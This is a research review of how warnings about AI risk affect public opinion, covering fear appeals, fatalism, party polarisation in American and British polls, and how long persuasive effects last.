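The first barrier comes from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their culture's values and their self-esteem. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard test. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, they all answer questions designed to show whether they have become more attached to their existing beliefs.

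Terror management theory has a large literature, but its main result has replicated poorly. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and could not reproduce a classic finding, with or without the original researchers' help. Treger and colleagues also reported failed replications. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, assessed between 643 and 825 studies for signs that journals had published successes and left out failures. A sceptical commentary on their work, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), suggests that their analysis may put an end to the theory.

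One part of the theory has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and confirmed that researchers can prompt thoughts of death. But the effect was stronger immediately than after a delay. Researchers had often found defensive reactions only after a delay, and explained this by assuming that people first suppress thoughts of death, which later return. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that the stronger immediate effect contradicts that assumption.

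A message about extinction probably makes people think about death, at least briefly, but there is little good evidence that this makes them cling to their existing beliefs and reject the warning. Some people may still find the subject too unpleasant to read about, but campaigners shouldn't treat that as an established general reaction.

### When does fear lead to action?

Research on health campaigns offers a better-tested account of how people respond to fear. Its best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) summarises. Applied to a warning about AI, it works roughly like this:

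1. The reader judges the threat. Would a catastrophe be serious, and could it affect me? If not, the reader has little reason to think further.
2. If the threat seems real, the reader becomes afraid and considers the remedy. Would compulsory safety testing work? Could I do anything to bring it about?
3. If both answers are yes, the reader tries to control the danger, for example by signing a petition.
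4. If either answer is no, the reader tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

Psychologists call the belief that a remedy works response efficacy, and the belief that one can carry it out self-efficacy. On this account, people who feel hopeless about preventing a danger come to deny it. Someone who says that AI will never cause extinction may have found the evidence weak, or may have found the danger unbearable because it seemed impossible to prevent. Both could write the same comments in a survey. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same evidence of danger and telling only half about a workable remedy. If fewer people in that half denied the danger, some of the denial in the other half was probably a defence against fear.

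The main evidence for the effect of fear is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Frightening messages improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so the typical person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, as the theory predicts, but that messages without one did not backfire. They found no evidence that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones. In 89 of the 248 studies the messages mentioned death, and this did not have the effects that terror management theory predicts. This result is more relevant to AI warnings than the laboratory tests of that theory, because it concerns messages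 that try to persuade people.

Frightening messages worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than an ongoing one, such as exercising. For campaigners, they may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than to volunteer regularly.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute over whether frightening messages work. Opponents argue that such messages make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases, and a 2013 analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects. Tannenbaum and colleagues used many more studies, which is a reason to give their average more weight, but only 71 of their 248 studies measured how afraid people felt. The others therefore offer little evidence that fear, rather than something else in the message, persuaded people.

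There is also less evidence about how fear affects behaviour than about how it affects what people say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

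AI differs from most health risks in that one person can rarely do much about it. A smoker can quit, but a worried voter can't test a company's AI model, and one signature will almost never decide whether a law passes. People who say they personally can't prevent an AI catastrophe are right, so saying it doesn't make them fatalists. Collective efficacy, the belief that enough people acting together could succeed, may be what matters. An AI message that told readers "you can do this", as health campaigns do, might sound false, while one that described a law, its supporters and a coming vote might not.

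### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, because both are global dangers that no individual can prevent. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven methods on 59,440 people in 63 countries, apparently in the same experiment that Li and Ji later analysed. One group saw "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change, and the control group read a passage of literature.

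The gloomy messages made people 12.1% more willing to share climate information on social media, the largest effect of any of the eleven methods on any outcome. They also increased willingness to share among people who generally didn't believe in climate change. But they reduced the effort people put into a tree-planting task, in which participants searched pages of numbers for particular combinations and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight. About half of participants finished all eight.

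This is only tentative evidence that gloom makes people talk more and do less. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against such a large problem, but they didn't test that explanation, and two other results count against it. First, two methods that didn't rely on gloom, a letter to a future generation and an appeal to work together, also reduced tree planting. Second, the methods that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who had spent several minutes on the survey may have been less willing to do a tedious task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, while several of the quicker methods now seemed to increase planting. The adjustment is only a rough guide, because people who read slowly may also differ from others in patience.

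The gloomy messages may also have backfired on one measure, as they appeared to lower support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. However, the researchers asked about belief only after the messages, so they had to estimate what each person had believed beforehand. They also looked at eleven methods, four outcomes and the whole range of belief, which makes it more likely that this result arose by chance. The finding is a good reason to check how sceptics respond to AI warnings, but not to assume that they will react badly.

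### How often do messages backfire?

Backfire is rare in experiments. To look for it, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people, correcting false beliefs on 52 political issues where people might be expected to resist changing their minds. They found no correction that backfired. Their experiments tested factual corrections rather than frightening warnings, but Tannenbaum and colleagues, who studied fear, also found no circumstances in which it backfired.

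In the experiments that compared a one-sided warning about AI with a control group, concern generally rose or stayed about the same. A few results might suggest dismissal or fatalism, but none shows that fear was the cause. Estimates of the risk fell when Grace and Young listed counterarguments, some political speeches about AI reduced petition signing, and two self-described experts lowered their estimates after the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied.

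A message can do harm without backfiring. It may leave people's views unchanged but make them less likely to read the same organisation's next message, or it may damage the reputation of everyone who campaigns on AI risk. Researchers who show people one message and ask only about AI straight afterwards would miss both effects.

### Do warnings about AI cause fatalism?

Two essays argue that frightening messages can lead to dismissal or fatalism, but neither tests its claim. *Defeatism as Disempowerment* (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that campaigners make collective action harder when they speak as if the outcome were already settled. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* (2026), which describes itself as theoretical, argues that long exposure to an abstract catastrophic risk can lead people and institutions to avoid the problem, defer to others too much or settle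 for symbolic action.

Some people seem to feel powerless about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents in Seismic's survey saw AI and other technological change as something that happens to them. One person who rejected the extinction statement in 2023 wrote that whatever AI becomes is inevitable. But Rethink Priorities analysed only the comments of people who disagreed with the statement, so its results leave out anyone who agreed that extinction should be a global priority but thought governments would never treat it as one. Neither finding shows that warnings made anyone feel powerless, since people may have felt that way already.

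The most relevant experiment on AI was a student's dissertation project with 1,200 Americans. It compared a control group with people who read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the danger, or one that combined the two. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers also found it less credible than the hopeful article's readers found theirs.

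All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article did slightly better than the other two, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which fits the theory of fear appeals. Both the frightening and the hopeful article also slightly increased people's intentions to look for more information and discuss the risks with others. If fear made people withdraw, one would expect the frightening article to reduce those intentions.

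These results are mildly reassuring, but the student measured confidence in regulation rather than hopelessness, and stated intentions rather than actions. The study also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results. The student described the work as highly imperfect and advised caution.

Other studies of AI messages are relevant to the question but don't answer it. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories about individual victims raised it most. Those stories had more effect because they were more vivid; perceived control, which the researchers also measured, did not explain the difference. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good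 AI* examined whether people's belief in what scientists can achieve together changed how they responded to messages, but only for messages in favour of AI.

In Britain, *UK Compass* used dial tests to compare five messages about AI policy. The highest-rated ones named who was responsible, a concrete consequence and a clear remedy. This fits the idea that people want to hear a solution, but the messages differed in several ways, and a high rating doesn't show that anyone felt less helpless. Similarly, planning may have worked well in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments because it made action seem more achievable, or because it reminded people to act.

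Climate researchers have studied these beliefs directly. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) tested 17 strategies, most of which made people think their own actions would have more impact. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (2026) reports an intervention that increased advocacy, activism and civic participation, as well as the motivations behind them.

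A study that measures only concern about AI could miss a fall in the belief that something can be done about it. Suppose that people sign a petition only if they believe both that AI is dangerous and that something can be done, and that the two beliefs are unrelated. If 40% hold the first belief and 60% hold the second, 24% will sign. If a warning then raises the first figure to 50% but lowers the second to 48%, the share who sign will still be 24%, but a researcher who asked only about danger would see just the ten-point rise in concern.

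A proper test would need four groups: one that reads a frightening warning, one that reads about a remedy, one that reads both and one that reads neither. Everyone would then say how dangerous they think AI is, whether the remedy would work and whether people like them could help bring it about, before deciding whether to sign a real petition. With about 1,600 people per group, researchers could detect a difference between two groups of a tenth of a standard deviation in any of these beliefs. They would need many more people to detect a small change in signatures, but this study could still show whether a warning makes people lose hope and whether mentioning a remedy prevents that.

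## Does making AI a political issue divide people?

Political speeches about AI can change people's views without driving left and right apart, at least when people don't know the speaker's party. Researchers have barely tested what happens once parties take sides. American Democrats and Republicans are about equally worried about AI, and majorities of both want more regulation, but their opinions of AI companies have begun to diverge.

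A political party can help campaigners by putting a law to a vote and rallying its supporters behind it. But if voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party may block safety laws for years.

### A speech by a politician without a party

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election. They wanted to know why AI had not divided voters as earlier economic upheavals had. At the time, the main parties in all three countries hardly mentioned AI in their election programmes or their leaders' Facebook posts.

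Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing (3,304 people) or one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised to promote AI and automation, saying they would raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue.

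All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each speech changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Sample | Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
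|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | Wants intervention | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| All countries | Willing to sign | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| United States | Wants intervention | −5.7 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| United States | Willing to sign | −5.1 | −5.1 | +2.4 |
| Germany | Wants intervention | −2.4 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Germany | Willing to sign | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Italy | Wants intervention | +0.4 | +8.5 | +10.8 |
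| Italy | Willing to sign | −1.9 | −3.0 | −0.7 |

In the full sample, every effect was statistically significant except the effect of the pessimistic speech on willingness to sign. The United States was the only country where willingness to sign fell by a statistically significant amount, but the differences between countries on this measure are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The speeches persuaded people. The pessimistic one also raised by 12.1 percentage points the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view, but it didn't steer people clearly towards policies that protect workers. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, education and tighter control of big technology companies. Respondents could tick as many of nine policies as they liked, so perhaps any speech about AI led them to tick more boxes.

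### Did politics put people off signing?

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than its results. An optimistic or balanced speech made people slightly less willing to sign a petition, but a pessimistic speech made no clear difference. The pessimistic speech's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. Campaigners who warn about AI would give a speech much like the pessimistic one, so the experiment gives them little reason to stay out of politics.

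Most of the fall after the optimistic speech (2.3 of the 3.0 points) came from the petition to protect workers. The fall is unsurprising, because a politician who says that AI will create jobs will reassure some people who would otherwise have signed that petition. The politician may well see this as a success.

The effect of the balanced speech is harder to explain, because the speech made people more supportive of intervention but less willing to sign petitions. Nearly all of the drop in willingness was for the optimistic petition. Hearing about AI's drawbacks may have put some people off signing that petition without worrying them enough to sign the pessimistic one.

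Fatigue may also have made readers of the speeches less willing to sign a petition, since they had to pass a comprehension test and the control group did not. But readers of the pessimistic speech had to pass a test too, and they were as willing to sign as the control group. The test also made some people quit, especially younger people and those with less education or lower incomes, so the groups were no longer quite alike. When Battiston and his co-authors reweighted the answers to correct for this, the effects became slightly stronger.

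All these figures measure what people said they would do. At the end of the survey, people could follow a link to sign the petition they had chosen. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only 320 people, about 3%, did. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the speeches people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether any speech changed the number of real signatures.

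### What counts as polarisation?

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the speeches reduced polarisation, which they measure as

4 × (share who are optimistic) × (share who are pessimistic).

The result is 0 if either camp is empty and 1 if each is half of the total. Before reading a speech, people described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. Of those who gave an opinion, about 16% were optimistic, 52% were pessimistic and the rest were balanced. That gives 4 × 0.16 × 0.52 ≈ 0.33.

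The researchers then applied the same formula to the petitions people chose. Compared with the control group, the index fell by 0.037 after the optimistic speech and by 0.095 after the balanced one, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one. Where the index fell, the balanced petition gained a larger share of the total mainly because fewer people chose the other two. Willingness to sign the balanced petition rose by 1.3 points at most, which is within the margin of error.

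For the real signatures on Change.org, the index was about half its original level. But this compares the opinions of about 8,000 people with the signatures of 320 unusually motivated people, so it is weak evidence that acting in public makes people more moderate.

The index also does not account for party. If half of all signatures go to the optimistic petition and half to the pessimistic one, the index is 1 whether each party's supporters split evenly between the petitions or every Republican signs one and every Democrat signs the other. A campaigner who needs votes from both parties would worry only about the second case.

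The speeches had similar effects on people who placed themselves on the left, in the centre and on the right. This is mildly reassuring, but if each group made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the left-right difference in willingness to sign would be about 6 points, so the researchers could have missed a difference larger than the overall effects.

### Why did the speeches weaken people's existing beliefs?

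The speeches mainly swayed people who had disagreed with them, so they brought the two camps closer together, though they might have been expected to push them further apart. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic and balanced speeches raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic.

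This may be partly because people who already fear job losses can't become much more afraid of them, while optimists can. Many people also didn't seem to have firm opinions. About 29% gave no clear view on AI and jobs, and fewer than a quarter knew that language models work by predicting patterns. And since parties had said so little about AI, voters could change their minds without disagreeing with their own party.

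Willingness to sign fell mainly among people who had no clear view beforehand. Optimists became less likely to choose the optimistic petition. They may have thought it had little chance of success, since in a follow-up survey even people who had chosen it expected the other two petitions to attract more signatures.

The polarisation index did rise among people over 65, people who dislike technology, people in jobs highly exposed to AI, and people not in work, education or training. Among the over-65s, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign any petition by 6.7 points and willingness to sign the pessimistic one by 7.7 points. Both rose by about 5 points among people not in work, education or training. These two groups overlap, because many of the people not in work must be retired.

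Battiston and his co-authors examined about a dozen groups, so some would probably stand out by chance, but a 7.7-point effect is too large to dismiss as chance. A gloomy speech about jobs therefore mobilised some people, many of whom no longer had a job. Similarly, in the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, people over 65 with adult children responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children.

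### What happens when parties take sides?

Respondents did not know the speaker's party, and 84% saw no political slant in the survey. In a real campaign, voters would know who was speaking and hear a rival's reply. Many would be guided by their own party's position, which political scientists call following a party cue.

Studies on other subjects have produced conflicting evidence about how strong party cues are. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018), in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, found that party leaders substantially affect how far apart their supporters' views of the economy are. But Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news stories barely changed people's views on policy, although earlier experiments with artificial texts had often found strong effects.

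The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democrats, asked voters about four proposals for the data centres that run AI, and named a party as the source of each. The table shows support by how people voted in the 2024 presidential election.

| Proposal | Source named | Harris voters | Trump voters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies must pay the full cost of their power | "Some Democrats" | 97% | 42% | 70% |
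| They must also use clean energy | "Some Democrats" | 94% | 24% | 58% |
| Pause on building new data centres | "Some Democrats" | 95% | 22% | 58% |
| AI companies voluntarily build their own power stations | "Some Republicans" | 17% | 93% | 56% |

The gap between the two groups of voters ranges from 55 to 76 points. Polls that don't mention a party show much smaller gaps. In a Morning Consult poll described in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 45% wanted to stop building data centres to reduce electricity demand, while 38% wanted to keep building them and expand the electricity supply. Both Republicans and Democrats leaned towards stopping.

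The party labels probably caused much of the gap, but nobody can tell how much from these polls because the think tank didn't show anyone the same proposals without a label. The Democratic proposals were also compulsory while the Republican one was voluntary, so a Harris voter who wants to force companies to pay might dismiss it as a sham whoever proposed it. The Morning Consult question also offered a different choice.

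A smaller contrast suggests that Donald Trump's name can raise Republican support for testing AI. In May, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it. When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked in June about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, 64% of Republicans were in favour, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

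The 13-point difference could be due to Trump's name or to the mention of national security. Trump had also signed an executive order on AI a few weeks before the second poll, so some Republicans may have had him in mind anyway. Still, the ARI result shows that a safety measure linked to Trump can be very popular with his party.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment that did randomly vary the party named, but as the one whose candidates had used AI deceptively rather than the one behind a policy. In one sample of 1,477 people, who on average liked the Republicans much more than the Democrats, 41% agreed that the development of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. That is nearly twice the share of Trump voters who backed the Democrats' pause on data centres. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests many Republicans don't object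 in principle to stopping AI projects.

A proper test would describe the same law, such as compulsory safety testing, to everyone. Some people would read that Trump supports it, some that Democratic leaders do, and some would see no name. To detect an endorsement that widens the gap in support between the parties by 10 points, researchers would need about 800 Republicans and 800 Democrats per version, or 4,800 people in total. They could add a version in which leaders of both parties support the law, which would interest campaigners most.

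### How far apart are American voters now?

The answer depends on whether a poll asks about AI's dangers, government rules or AI companies. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked people about their concern over AI. Axios's *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reported a Harris poll on how people's opinions of AI had changed and how they expected it to affect them. The table also includes the Miami Herald's report of the AIPI poll.

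| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Supports government review of the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% |
| Axios, May 2026 | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 35% | 44% |
| Axios, May 2026 | Expects AI to harm their career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% |

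Supporters of the two parties were equally worried in the Pew survey, but they differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI. Majorities in both parties supported the review of advanced models, despite a 12-point gap. The gap was even smaller in a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, described in the ScienceBlog report *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Two in three of the 1,330 adults surveyed thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, and Democrats, independents and Republicans were about equally likely to think so.

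Democrats and Republicans have diverged most in their opinions of AI companies. They viewed these companies about equally well in 2024, but Republicans have since warmed to them and Democrats have turned against them (The Washington Times, 2026). Liking the companies hasn't made Republicans oppose rules, however. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes a poll in which Trump voters were more optimistic about AI but still wanted safeguards.

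The party in power may affect these opinions. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, average Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Perhaps people are more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own side controls the government. If so, the gap could reverse when the presidency next changes party. But this is a single case, and other events that winter could have caused the shift.

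Messages can also divide voters who start with similar worries. Trump voters responded more than others to warnings about weapons of mass destruction. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives found company leaders' warnings less convincing than liberals did.

Local politicians also shared worries about AI but favored different remedies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it.

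| Agrees that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic officials | 75% | 84% |
| Republican officials | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap halved as AI became widely known, because Republicans' views shifted much more than Democrats'. If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, the margin of error on that change would be about 12 points, so the narrowing is probably real. Officials from both parties had similar expectations about most risks and benefits, but they disagreed more about remedies. Democrats were more supportive of higher company taxes, stronger welfare programmes and checks on AI used in hiring. A campaigner could therefore get both parties to agree that AI is dangerous and still fail to win one party's support for a bill.

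### Does Britain divide along party lines?

In Britain, where more than two parties compete, worry about AI is common among voters moving both left and right. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) draws on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups. Support for the governing Labour Party had fallen 13 to 24 points in every region since the 2024 election. The voters it had lost were more worried about AI than those it had kept. Lost voters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the left-wing Greens, while those who didn't tended to move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party.

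The survey doesn't establish Stone's conclusion that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map". People unhappy with the government and the economy may worry more about many things, including AI, and may have left Labour for other reasons. To support the claim, he would need to follow the same voters over time and show that worry about AI predicted who left Labour, even among people with similar views on issues like immigration and the cost of living.

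He also sorts the public into six "mindsets" according to how worried or excited they are about AI, who they think will gain from it and whether it is moving too fast. He reports that the mindsets predict views on AI policy better than any demographic trait does, though this is partly because he based the groups on attitudes to AI. The mindsets may still be useful to campaigners. The two whose members were most likely to switch parties together make up over a third of the electorate, and at least 94% of each wanted stronger laws.

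Among all adults, the figure was 85%. Respondents had to choose between strong laws to make AI safe and trusting companies to innovate responsibly without more rules. Few people want to trust companies that much, so a milder alternative would probably have attracted more support. The public was much more evenly split, by only seven points, on whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve its services. Labour's remaining voters tended to favour sharing, while the voters it had lost tended to oppose it and felt more strongly.

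Messages on copyright, infrastructure and worker protection were among those that did well in the survey's dial tests of five policy messages. Concrete proposals like these scored between 71 and 76 out of 100. People liked hopeful messages with no clear plan and nobody named as responsible while they were listening, but on reflection they rated them much lower and split by party. Such messages would have seemed to unite people if judged only by the live ratings.

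Describing regulation as reining in the power of technology billionaires appealed to both Green and Reform voters. Most Reform voters preferred this to a pro-business alternative, which suggests that hostility to technology companies need not be limited to the left.

In the United States, one party could use a similar message against the other. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), which draws on experiments with over a thousand political videos on many subjects, reports that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In one script, the speaker promises a new job, paid for by companies and billionaires, to anyone who loses theirs to AI, and says of opponents, "They work for the bots."

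The idea behind the script also appeals to many Trump voters. When Blue Rose Research asked about it without naming a party, 46% of Trump voters said that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 30% said that companies should profit as much as the market allows. Among Harris voters, the split was 64% to 18%. Candidates from either party could therefore win votes with this message, but Trump voters may like it less once it becomes known as a Democratic attack on Republicans.

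*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, dismisses the Blue Rose report as a Democratic messaging document because the report's final aim was to find language that helps Democrats. That aim doesn't make the poll answers false, but the main risk for campaigners who want support from both parties is that a strategist trying to win an election has no reason to choose a message that leaves the parties equally popular.

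### Could AI go the way of climate change?

American politicians of both parties once supported action on climate change. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, proposed a national limit on emissions. Climate change has since become one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, and some people who worry about AI fear the same will happen to it. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, an essay on an internet forum, warns that if one party came to oppose all safety measures, there would be little hope of preventing the worst dangers.

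Appealing to everyone may not prevent a political split. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another forum essay, points out that climate change divided people even though campaigners talked about saving the planet for everyone's children. The essay blames the split partly on industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes and drilling limits, and that spent decades and billions making the issue look left-wing. It also argues that the proposed remedies resembled things the left already wanted.

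Both conditions could apply to AI. Strict rules would cost some very rich companies money, and many conservatives distrust regulation and international treaties, whatever the problem. A warning that AI could kill everyone would not prevent either kind of opposition to a bill, even though it is as universal as a warning about the planet.

Research on state legislatures suggests how AI might become a partisan issue. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills often won support from both parties because neither party was identified with the subject and legislators deferred to experts without party ties. Supporters could also attach a bill to whichever policy area was least controversial. Agreement became harder as AI became tied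 to areas where the parties already disagreed, lobbyists organised and legislators moved from modest measures to stronger rules. Only about 2% of invited legislators answered the survey, so the detailed histories of the laws are better evidence than the survey.

Data centres now connect AI to climate politics. Climate Power, a climate politics organisation, has been advising candidates to talk about pollution from data centres, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026). Campaigners for AI safety testing could lose Republican support if voters come to see every restriction on AI as part of the Democrats' environmental programme.

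Beliefs about AI's economic effects may already partly follow party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt, and these views matched people's existing political preferences. The researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

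There are also good reasons to think that AI will not follow the same path. Republican voters are about as worried as Democrats. Republican leaders also disagree with each other about regulation, which makes it harder for the party to turn AI into a test of loyalty. Politico reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempts to override state AI laws, and that the Trump administration objected to an AI safety bill from Republicans in Utah. The Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against overriding state laws, notes that Republican leaders in Congress had twice failed to pass a measure blocking state regulation.

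Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In a Rainey Center poll, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on the issue by 38% to 37%, and Climate Power (2026) found a Democratic lead of only three points. AI also affects both conservative and liberal concerns, including family life, children's safety, national security, jobs and the power of large companies, so a politician who dismissed every worry about it as left-wing would be dismissing the views of many of their own voters.

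Democrats and Republicans could still divide over some AI policies but not others. They might agree on protecting children from chatbots and testing models for weapons risks, but fight over taxes on AI companies or help for people who lose their jobs. Campaigners for safety testing would then have a reason to keep testing in a separate bill, even if combining it with other measures would attract more supporters at first.

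The dispute over data centres may be an early sign of whether AI will become a partisan issue. In August 2026, candidates' positions on data centres still did not split by party, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). Some Republicans were proposing restrictions, and politicians in both parties said that companies should not pass their costs on to consumers. But Climate Power was urging Democrats to campaign on the issue, arguing that Trump "owns the party's position" and that other Republicans would follow him. If Republican candidates drop their proposals as Democrats take up the issue, that would be a warning that party loyalty can override a worry shared by voters on both sides.

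## How long do the effects last?

There is little evidence on how long the effects of AI risk messages last. In one experiment, people who had read a political speech about AI gave much the same answers two months later as people who hadn't. But too few people took part in the follow-up to show whether the effect had vanished or only shrunk. Americans as a whole, however, became more worried about AI in 2023 and have stayed about as worried since.

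Most experiments on AI risk messages end within minutes. Kestin and Soares, for example, surveyed their Harvard audience only before and right after the event. Campaigners need effects that last, because a vote on an AI law may come months after people hear the argument for it.

### Two months after a speech

In December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after their experiment with political speeches, Battiston and colleagues surveyed the participants again. Of the original 11,418 participants, 2,991 responded. Before mentioning the speeches, the researchers asked again whether policymakers should intervene on AI and automation.

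In the first survey, the pessimistic speech raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. In the second, the groups did not differ significantly on that question (p = 0.80) or on any specific policy (p above 0.30).

The follow-up was small for this purpose. If the 2,991 people were spread evenly over the four groups, each had about 750. With support near 64%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

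1.96 × √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 750) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percentage points.

Half of the original effect, a little over 3 points, could therefore have survived without reaching significance.

With four groups of this size, the high p-value implies that no two groups differed by more than about 2.5 points. The researchers would have found a significant difference more than nine times in ten if all three speeches had kept their full effects, but only a little more than one time in three if all three had kept half. The effects very probably shrank, but they may not have disappeared.

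About three-quarters of the original participants are also missing from the follow-up. If the people the speeches had moved most were less likely to return, the results exaggerate how much the effects faded. The researchers could check this by looking at the first answers of the 2,991 people who came back to see whether the speeches had little effect on them even then.

Even if the effect did fade, that doesn't prove people forgot the speech. The control group may have heard warnings about jobs from the news and caught up with those who had read the pessimistic speech, in which case the speech only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. About 40% of the people in the follow-up had read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI, and 25% had looked up a political leader's position. In the same months, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government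 fell.

### How fast do other political messages fade?

Research on other subjects gives a rough idea of how long the effects of AI risk messages might last. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby published two experiments with newspaper opinion articles on subjects such as climate change and a flat tax. The articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale. About half of that effect remained after ten days, and most of that half remained after a month.

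The effects of conversations with chatbots seem to fade at a similar rate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models argue for positions on hundreds of political issues. When they questioned some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

If the effect of the pessimistic speech about AI had faded at these rates, between 2.4 and 3.4 of its 6.7 points would have remained after a month, and perhaps less after two. Battiston and his co-authors could easily have missed an effect of that size, so their result is not evidence that messages about AI fade faster than other political messages.

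These rates also explain why good follow-ups are rare. Suppose a warning raises support for a safety law by 3 points and 40% of that survives for a month. To detect the remaining 1.2 points with 80% power, researchers would need about 27,000 people per group. If only a quarter of participants came back, as in the speech experiment, they would have to start with more than 100,000 per group. A more realistic plan is to begin with a stronger message, such as a long article, and measure opinion on a fine scale before and after.

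### Reminders and new information

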